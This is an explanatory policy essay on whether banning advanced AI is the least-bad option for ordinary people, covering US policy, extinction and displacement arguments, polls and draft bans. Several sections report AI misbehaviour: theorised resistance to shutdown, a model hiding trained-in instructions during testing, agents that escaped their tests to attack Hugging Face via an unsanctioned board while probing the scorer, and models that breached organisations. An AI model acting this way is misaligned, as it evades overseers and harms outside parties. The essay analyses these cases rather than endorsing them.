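# Whether Banning Advanced AI Is the Least-Bad Option for Ordinary People

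## The three options and who counts as ordinary people

A ban on advanced artificial intelligence would be a law or treaty forbidding anyone, including governments, from building or using AI systems above a stated level of ability. Some supporters argue only that a ban would harm most people somewhat, but less than any alternative. Others want development to continue, or want only the state to have the technology. The disagreement has reached American electoral politics. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing "too fast". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed legislation to ban superintelligence permanently.

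Advanced AI means general-purpose AI at least as capable as the strongest current systems, which users can instruct in plain language to write, program, analyse or act on a computer. American policymakers usually call these systems "frontier models". The Center for American Progress, a progressive policy group, defines that term in almost the same way in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and notes that the benchmark moves because the strongest system of one year is ordinary the next. A ban needs a fixed threshold, and the various proposals set different ones.

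Superintelligence is a narrower term for AI that surpasses human ability in nearly all fields of thought. The word is now ambiguous because President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (White House *Fact Sheet*, 2026). An American official may therefore use it for existing AI, such as a customer-service chatbot, while Sanders uses it for something that nobody has built yet.

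### The options and their near neighbours

Under a full ban, no company, individual or government may build or use advanced AI. Unlike most of what politicians call a ban, this one also covers armies and intelligence services. If development proceeds, companies may build systems as capable as they can. Ordinary law still applies to them and their customers, and they may accept voluntary commitments, but no rule limits what a system can do. Under state-only use, a government may build or use advanced AI, directly or through contractors, but the public may not.

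Real policies often fall between the three options, and four of them are easy to mistake for a full ban. One is a partial ban, which applies only to some actors, countries or uses.

A pause is a halt that ends when stated conditions are met. In late 2026 the advocacy group Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that the pause would give Congress time to write good legislation, which is a different aim from Sanders's permanent prohibition. Someone must have the authority to decide when the conditions for lifting a pause have been met, and the chips, data centres and engineers remain in place for a restart.

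A licence is permission that a developer must obtain in advance from an authority that can refuse. Licensing presumes that some applicants will succeed, so fewer firms build the most capable systems, but they do still build them, on terms that officials set. A restriction on uses allows a system to exist but forbids particular acts with it. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains one of the mildest such restrictions. It told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which was already a crime.

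### What "least-bad" asks

The least-bad option is the one that ranks above the others, though all of them may be poor. The ranking has to compare the options as people would really carry them out. Under a ban, inspectors would have to look for evaders, and some governments would cheat. If companies were left to proceed, they would have accidents, and their owners would keep much of the gain. If only officials could use the technology, some of them would abuse it. Much argument about AI policy goes wrong by comparing a flawless version of one option with a realistic version of another. Neither the danger of development nor the fact that some would evade a ban is enough to settle whether a ban is the least-bad option.

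The comparison also needs a measure of what people stand to gain or lose, and five things cover most of it.

- **Survival** is the chance of living through the coming decades without dying in a catastrophe, whether the cause is loss of control (AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct), a weapon somebody built with AI's help, or a war over the technology.
- **Health** covers illness and treatment, including medicines that would arrive sooner with AI than without it.
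- **Income** takes in wages, transfers, savings and what money will buy.
- **Political influence** rests on votes and also on bargaining power, the leverage people have because others need their work, taxes or military service.
- **Personal liberty** is freedom from surveillance and coercion, and the freedom to own a computer and run what one likes on it.

Survival and health are separate measures because a policy that lowers the risk of catastrophe may also delay a cure. None of the three options is worse on all five measures for everyone, so the result depends on how much weight each measure gets, which differs from person to person.

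### A patient, an office worker and a farmer

Ordinary people are those who do not own, direct or govern advanced AI and who live mainly on income from work, transfers or modest savings. This group includes nearly everyone alive, and its members' interests conflict with one another.

A 75-year-old with heart failure who lives on a pension has perhaps twelve years left. She has no job to lose, so automation threatens her income only through the pension fund or the public budget. Faster medical research could help her a great deal, but only if it leads to treatments soon.

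A 23-year-old in her first office job is in nearly the opposite position. Her work is drafting, checking and scheduling, which current systems already partly do, and she has forty years of earnings at stake. She can wait a decade for a treatment she will not need until she is sixty, and she would lose far more in a catastrophe.

To illustrate how far apart this puts them with invented numbers, suppose a ban would remove some risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone soon, but would delay new treatments by ten years. If the patient has twelve years left and the delay shortens her life by an expected 1.5 years, the ban is worth it to her only when the risk it removes exceeds 1.5 ÷ 12, or 12.5%. The office worker has about 57 years left and loses, say, half a year to the delay, so her break-even risk is 0.5 ÷ 57, a little under 1%. If the ban is permanent, she never gets the treatments. If that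 shortens her life by five years, her break-even risk rises to about 9%. The patient's stays the same, because with twelve years left, a ten-year pause and a permanent ban are nearly the same policy for her.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to the Associated Press, which is above all three thresholds. Even if the estimate is right, it does not settle the matter, because "badly" includes outcomes that kill nobody and no real ban would remove the whole risk. The calculation also leaves out income, influence and liberty, on which the patient and the office worker differ again.

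The third person is a farmer in a poor country, with a cheap phone and a few hectares. Office software will not replace her soon. She could gain from crop advice, better weather forecasts or a diagnosis where there is no doctor, and older or smaller models, which most proposals would not restrict, may provide much of that. What sets her apart is that she has no vote in the United States or China, where the companies and governments that decide about advanced AI mostly sit, yet a catastrophe would still reach her. Under state-only use by a foreign power, she would have no enforceable claim to any benefits. A policy can therefore suit American voters and still be bad for most ordinary people, since most of them are not American.

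### How advanced AI is built

Every restriction has to act on something physical or on somebody's conduct, and the way companies build AI limits the choice.

Production starts with specialised chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers use tens of thousands of them in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town. Governments can exert control most easily at this stage, because few companies can design or manufacture the chips and data centres are hard to hide, which makes both easier to count.

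American policy currently promotes the growth of computing power in some ways and restricts it in others. In early December 2026, Trump signed a bipartisan law that shortens federal approval for energy and infrastructure projects, which his administration expects to allow more data centres (Associated Press, *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*). Meanwhile, the Commerce Department restricts exports of the best chips to China. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese developers got around those restrictions by renting time on the same chips in data centres abroad, so controlling computing power requires controlling its rental as well as its sale. The department addressed this loophole with an interim rule on 16 November.

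The next stage is training. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn an input into an output. These numbers start out random. The developer's software gives the model some text, has it predict the next word or fragment, measures the error and adjusts every number slightly to reduce it, then repeats this over trillions of fragments. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding it for following instructions, solving problems and completing tasks.

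As a common rule of thumb, the number of calculations in the first phase is about six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion fragments thus needs about 9 × 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can estimate this figure before training begins, so lawmakers like to regulate by compute threshold, a legal limit set by the number of calculations used to train a model. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, so over time a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover, unless someone lowers it.

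Once training is over, the product is a file, and what its owner does with that file affects later control of the model more than anything else in the process. Most leading American companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access over the internet. The company can then see what people ask, refuse some requests, give certain customers a stronger version, or switch the model off. A government that wants to restrict the model also has only one company to reach. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both, as the Center for American Progress recounts.

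An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Users can copy it, alter it and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot switch it off or recall it. Open weights also let a clinic or a small firm in a poor country run a capable model without a foreign company's permission, provided it can get the hardware. A full ban on use would have to deal with the copies already on private machines, and this is the part of a ban most likely to infringe on personal liberty.

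### Where policy stands

AI development continues in the United States under commitments that are formally voluntary. The main legal document is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In it, he instructed federal agencies to design a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they select together with officials.

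Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section may be read to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a prohibition, because it does not stop Congress from creating a licence or an agency from using powers it holds under other laws. The order is often described as a rejection of mandatory licensing, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, likewise finds that it stops short of formal licensing or preclearance.

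The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has done the latter, citing the June action against Anthropic and what followed. Two weeks after that action, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The voluntary framework was reportedly complete in early August but still unpublished when the Center wrote.

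The group is a political opponent of the administration, and OpenAI's statement does not show what would have happened if the company had refused. Still, a company that holds back a product until officials approve it is acting like a licence-holder. Ordinary people don't get the protections that come with a real licence, such as published criteria and a right to challenge the decision in court. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical case in which an administration secretly names its own party a trusted partner before an election and leaves the other party out. The access gap is the difference between the strongest AI anyone can use and the strongest an ordinary person can use. In this case the gap would be small, but it would directly affect political influence.

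On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests.

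Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that will not build AI itself. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, according to Financial Express in *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", AFP reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

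Since then the executive branch has mostly added enforcement against misuse. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the Justice Department set up its own task force on 13 October to coordinate cases against criminals and foreign states that exploit AI. The larger change was the November election, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They take over in January 2027.

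Their leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" to ensure that companies can stop their own systems. All of these would allow development to continue under conditions. Lawmakers have not agreed on which to pass or whether federal rules should override state rules. The administration has tried to displace state AI laws by executive order and agency statement, but no statute backs the attempt, as Broadband Breakfast observed in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Even some company heads now want a slower pace. A full ban would still have to get past a president who, through the end of 2026, has resisted much weaker rules, arguing that China would gain from any delay.

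## The case for banning advanced AI for everyone

Supporters of a ban that would bind governments as well as companies make three arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, argue that a superintelligence would escape control and kill everyone. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that general AI would replace people even if somebody controlled it. A wider coalition argues that the companies are endangering billions of people without asking them. Someone who thinks engineers could control a superintelligence may still object to being replaced by it, and not being asked is a reason to object even for people who are unsure about the other two arguments.

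### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter version of the argument, starts from the claim that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. In about a year, Go programs went from losing every match against the weakest professionals to winning every match against the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding chips to a machine is far easier than enlarging a brain.

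AI that can do AI research would speed up AI development further. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited AI scientist, argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that an AI could do this without matching people at everything. If it matched the best AI researchers, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once to build a successor.

MIRI also claims that any system able to carry out long, difficult plans will behave as though it has goals. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which presumably feels nothing about winning but finds another route to checkmate whatever its opponent does. A system that could run a company for years would need similar persistence. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and so do money, computing power and freedom from interference. MIRI therefore expects a very capable system to resist shutdown and attempts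 to change its goals, even if nobody programmed it to.

This concern depends on MIRI's central premise that developers cannot choose a model's goals. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet tell from its trained parameters what goals it would pursue in an unfamiliar situation.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI pursue what people intend. Researchers divide it into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that people would still endorse after a very capable system had fully achieved it. Inner alignment means getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem, because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. It compares training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, and it produced people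 who like sugar and fat, tastes that served them well before junk food existed. MIRI likewise expects a trained system's goals to match its developer's wishes only under conditions like those of training.

Companies usually fix a faulty product after it fails. MIRI argues that this would not work for superintelligence, because a system strong enough to seize power has a reason to behave well until it is ready, and so would pass the same tests as a system too weak to try. Developers would therefore learn whether their methods worked only when a system could already defeat them, and nobody would get a second try if the methods failed. The system could cause human extinction without malice, either by putting the land, water and sunlight people depend on to other uses or by acting to prevent them from building a rival.

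On those premises, nobody should build a superintelligence first, and the ban has to cover governments. If whoever builds the system loses control of it, a democracy gains nothing by building it before a dictatorship does. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the book's website, that the treaties they advocate would stop governments from building superintelligence too.

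These arguments concern superintelligence, but a ban on advanced AI would also cover the strongest systems in use today. MIRI argues that nobody can tell in advance which system will become superintelligent, so developers must stop well before that point. That makes the wider ban a safety margin, which is worth less if superintelligence is decades away or impossible.

### The agents that broke out of their tests

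When MIRI wrote *The Problem*, most of the evidence came from staged experiments. In January 2024, for example, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model they had given secret instructions in training could hide those instructions during testing. In 2026, real organisations were affected.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, models that act on a computer with little supervision. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them.

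METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wrote in Townhall that more than a thousand agents attacked, which is closer to METR's count of the agents that used the board. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

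Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured, some as early as April, the Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

These incidents support part of MIRI's argument. OpenAI's agents appear to have sought information about their score in ways OpenAI had not approved, which is roughly what MIRI would expect from training that rewards a score. OpenAI also did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after the victim had made it public, and it could not correct their behaviour before it had noticed it.

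But the agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked of them. Anthropic's misconfiguration was a human mistake. Neither case shows that an agent had lasting goals of its own or could have defeated a determined attempt to switch it off. The people involved found the failures, published accounts of them and tightened their controls. MIRI says this kind of ordinary trial and error would be impossible with superintelligence, and it can answer that the companies got a second try only because the agents were weak. That may be right, but then no amount of safe experience with weaker systems could count heavily against the theory.

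### How far the experts disagree

Critics of the book point to this weakness. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), AI entrepreneurs whose own critics say their work will destroy the world, object that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question is the most relevant to whether developers get only one try. If several years of serious but survivable accidents come first, developers and governments may learn enough to change course.

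MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Suppose extinction requires four things: AI passes human level, it acts on goals, the goals are wrong, and it can defeat humanity. For the chance of all four to exceed 90%, each must be about 97% likely on average, given the ones before it. If each is 80% likely, the total falls to 41%, and at 50% it falls to about 6%. MIRI would say that this single chain understates the danger because many separate routes lead to disaster. Even so, people who disagree only moderately about each premise can reach very different totals.

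Other researchers' estimates do vary this much. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, Common Dreams reported in November 2026, although in 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes the risk from present models as low but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. At the other extreme, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies that superintelligence is coming and sees the danger in the people who control the technology. All of these numbers are judgements, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate.

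Bengio argues that the uncertainty favours caution. When everyone could die, he thinks, the people who say there is nothing to worry about should have to produce strong evidence. He also thinks controlling the risk is worth finding a cure for cancer a bit later, though people who need that cure may disagree.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the heart patient's break-even risk was 12.5%, and the office worker's was about 1% for a ten-year pause and 9% for a permanent ban. If the true risk is 10% and an imperfectly enforced ban removes half of it, the risk falls by five percentage points. That is enough to justify a pause for the office worker, but not a permanent ban for her or either policy for the patient. Someone who accepts MIRI's 90% would choose a ban for both women even if it worked only a quarter of the time. The expert disagreement therefore matters a great deal for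 the old and for the choice between a pause and a permanent ban, but much less for whether the young should want a pause.

Some people who fear losing control of AI do not call for a ban. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and he called on the industry to change course. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to. Fithian himself proposes that companies stop training new frontier models and that the halt be made international through negotiations with China.

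### Aguirre's case for tools

Aguirre shares MIRI's doubts about control, but part of his case would hold even if engineers solved that problem. He would prohibit artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that has three properties together: it acts on its own, works across many fields and performs at a very high level. He calls systems that lack at least one of these properties "Tool AI". An auction-bidding bot has only autonomy, a small language model is general but weak, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, can play only Go. Aguirre would keep building Tool AI, taking more care over systems that combine two of the properties.

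*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, explains why he thinks controlled AGI would still be harmful. AI companies' safeguards can make a model refuse to help with a bomb, but they will not stop an employer from replacing staff with the model, because the companies permit that use and profit from it. If AI can do whatever most workers can do, and more cheaply, those workers lose income and, with it, bargaining power.

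Competition would then push the people still in charge to hand their decisions to AI. Suppose a chief executive's rivals use AGI to decide faster and better than she can. She has to use it too or fall behind. Its advice is usually good, and after a while she can no longer follow its reasoning, so her job shrinks to approving what it recommends. A general facing an army with AI-assisted command is under the same pressure. Each of them delegates for sensible reasons, but people end up with little control over their institutions, which nobody intended.

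Aguirre also thinks control would make war more likely. An obedient AGI could give its owner a decisive advantage, so every other nuclear power would have reason to seize or destroy it before it was ready. He sees four ways a race to build AGI could end. The competitors could agree to stop or be forced to, one could win and stop the rest, they could wreck one another's ability to continue, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. He considers a safe victory implausible because the other powers would anticipate it.

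The evidence for these claims is uneven. Aguirre can point to students, artists and programmers who already feel compelled to use AI because others do, so the pressure to delegate is real, but he is forecasting how far it would go. The argument about war is an analysis of incentives, and no country has yet attacked another to stop an AI project.

His plan is attractive because people would supposedly give up little. In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. Medicine already has biologists and chemists, he says, and better instruments would let them work faster without large numbers of artificial scientists. He concedes that slower progress towards cures would be "a real cost", but thinks waiting is better. If AGI later becomes safe, almost everyone will still be alive to benefit, whereas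 a failed rush to build it could leave nobody alive. "Almost everyone" excludes the heart patient and anyone else who would die during the wait.

The weak point is that Aguirre doesn't estimate how much a ban would slow medicine. Supporters of general AI can cite mathematics, where Thayer writes that unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have solved hundreds of open problems, though OpenAI says some of its results could contain errors. Success in mathematics doesn't establish that general AI would be better than specialised tools at finding drugs, which people must still test on patients. Even Thayer, who wants much more computing power devoted to disease, writes that Americans are entitled to ask which diseases AI has cured since Amodei made his grand predictions in 2024.

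Tools would not protect the office worker completely. Aguirre expects them to displace many workers too, though over years, and says governments would probably need to provide some form of universal basic income or assets. He also wants strong limits on the public release of powerful models, so a clinic in a poor country that relies on open weights could lose access to the better models. He suggests public and non-profit AI developers as a partial remedy, but they would need funding that the farmer's government may not be able to provide.

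A tool can also become an agent without much new research. Developers already turn language models into agents by connecting them to software that lets them act. A law based on Aguirre's three properties would therefore have to control how people use a general model as well as how capable it is. Aguirre wrote that tools were probably manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the best systems of the time, but the best systems have since become much more capable.

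### The argument from consent

The third argument, which depends less on any theory of what AI will do, is that anyone running an activity that puts other people's lives at serious risk needs agreement from those people, or from an institution entitled to speak for them. On this view, AI companies have neither kind of agreement and should stop until they get one. Bengio makes a related point when he calls the risk an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. The companies' owners keep the profits, but extinction would also kill people who never bought a share or used a chatbot.

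The best-known demand for consent is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can do so safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The early signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

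The statement proposes a pause that could last indefinitely, since it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The proposal is also narrower than a full ban on advanced AI, since companies could still develop anything short of superintelligence.

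The lack of consent is not enough on its own to justify a ban. Drivers impose small risks on pedestrians without their consent, and society allows it. AI would be different because of the size of the risk, so the consent argument depends partly on the argument about control. A ban also burdens people without their consent. The heart patient could object that she never agreed to have a treatment delayed. Her objection is weaker in one respect, because withholding a possible benefit usually needs less justification than creating a new danger, but the result for her might be the same.

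Defenders of the companies could reply that elected governments have the authority to consent for their citizens. Trump, who won an election, opposes slowing down. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Senator Sanders as saying that the public has had "virtually no input" into decisions made by a few very rich people. But this dispute is an American one, and the farmer's government has not agreed to the risk on her behalf.

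Using AI products, as hundreds of millions of people do every day, does not amount to accepting the technology as a whole. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter has agreed only to use that chatbot, and she could not agree to her neighbour's exposure to a future superintelligence even if she wanted to. Pressure of the kind Aguirre describes also matters here. A programmer who will lose clients unless she uses AI is making a real choice, but it is little evidence of whether she would like the technology to exist. Use does show that people value the products they already have, which is a reason to be wary of a ban that takes them away.

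### What the polls asked

Polls are more direct evidence of what people would agree to, but the results depend heavily on the choices pollsters offer. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed. Public First, polling for Politico, asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and gave a reason for each. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers Public First's American results, and the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) covers all six countries Public First polled.

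Two other September polls, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), distinguished slowing down from stopping. The AP-NORC poll, reported in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), asked only about speed. An earlier Axios Harris poll, reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), contrasted care with speed.

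| Poll | Respondents | Choice offered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | American public | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance fast despite errors | 77% to 23% | The Daily Beast |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | American public | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64% agree | Hardin |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27%, 8% | Los Angeles Times |
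| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI temporarily and banning superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pause because AI is advanced enough, or continue because stronger models will bring large benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | The Blaze |
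| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Several views on pace, including slowing down and stopping completely | Most want to slow down, very few to stop | CBS News |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Four options, including "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |

When people can only support or oppose a specific halt, about two-thirds support it. Support falls below half when the alternative comes with a promise of benefits, and only 30% choose to stop when they can choose to slow down instead. The wording probably explains much of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the samples and policies also differed. The CBS result is the lowest because stopping "completely" sounds permanent, while the halt in Quinnipiac's question ends once somebody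 has evaluated the systems.

None of these polls found majority support for the present pace. In September 2023, long before the Hugging Face attack, 63% of voters in a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans already said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. But campaigners sometimes overstate the results. The Future of Life Institute found that 5% of Americans favoured the unregulated status quo, and its president, Max Tegmark, took this to mean that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% could include people who want both safety rules and a race.

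The level of public fear that polls report also depends on which answers are added together. Politico's headline figure, that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity, combines 17% who considered destruction almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about human survival, but nearly half of them were only "somewhat" concerned. It also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents, the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares put first.

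The polls give little support to the part of a full ban that would bind governments. Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, so its question didn't cover military programmes. Most respondents to the CBS poll thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, and Public First found that almost half of Trump's voters wanted the country to keep up even if that meant taking risks. Support for a pause was also close to half in the other five countries Public First surveyed, which were Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. All six countries are rich, so these figures don't show what the farmer would agree to.

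## What the proposed bans would forbid and whom they would bind

A law against superintelligence, unlike a poll question about it, has to state which systems it covers and whether the army must obey it too. MIRI's governance researchers drafted a treaty in November 2025. Sanders and Casar drafted an American bill in September 2026, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted a British bill that reached Parliament the same month. All three texts would forbid superintelligence, but they differ widely on everything short of it, and only the treaty clearly binds governments.

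### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would assure one another that neither they nor anyone else was advancing AI towards superintelligence. The pause would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, perhaps for decades.

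Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so the working rules limit computation. The treaty would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. A developer would need approval and monitoring from the coalition's authorities for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller ones. A model trained on 15 trillion text fragments would reach the upper limit at about 11 billion parameters, which is small today, by the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per fragment. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, used roughly four and five times the upper limit, respectively. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limits low because they consider a limit that is too high far more dangerous than one that is too low, and because they expect better algorithms to make a future model trained with 10²⁴ operations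 more capable than one trained with that many now.

The two-tier design is older than MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has a "Moratorium Threshold" that no developer could cross and a "Danger Threshold" above which states would have to regulate developers. It would also explicitly ban human-level AI. MIRI's draft is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research, but it relies on its limits to do so.

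A second limit would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could break the approval rule within weeks, but could not quickly train a prohibited model. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around 40% of its rated speed, 16 chips would pass 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

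Better algorithms could make both limits ineffective, so the treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Developing a way to train large models on ordinary computers, for example, would undermine verification. They describe these restrictions as narrow, but the restrictions apply at any scale, so a researcher could break them with a small experiment.

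Verification would start with finding the chips. Police and intelligence agencies would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, while the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities, to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of these inspections. Research leaves less physical evidence, so the coalition would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor it.

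The bans would also affect countries that did not join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere. The coalition would therefore offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that failed, it could impose sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and it could disrupt a project it considered dangerous.

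The farmer's government might gain something by signing the agreement, but it would have little say in how it is run. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as the first members and others joining later. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful AI and creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course carries more.

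### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their description of superintelligence became narrower in between. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

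The change from matching to exceeding could affect whether a model is banned. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Astra does qualify, and AGI means matching people at most mental work, the first definition would have made the model illegal on its release. OpenAI would have a much better defence under the later wording.

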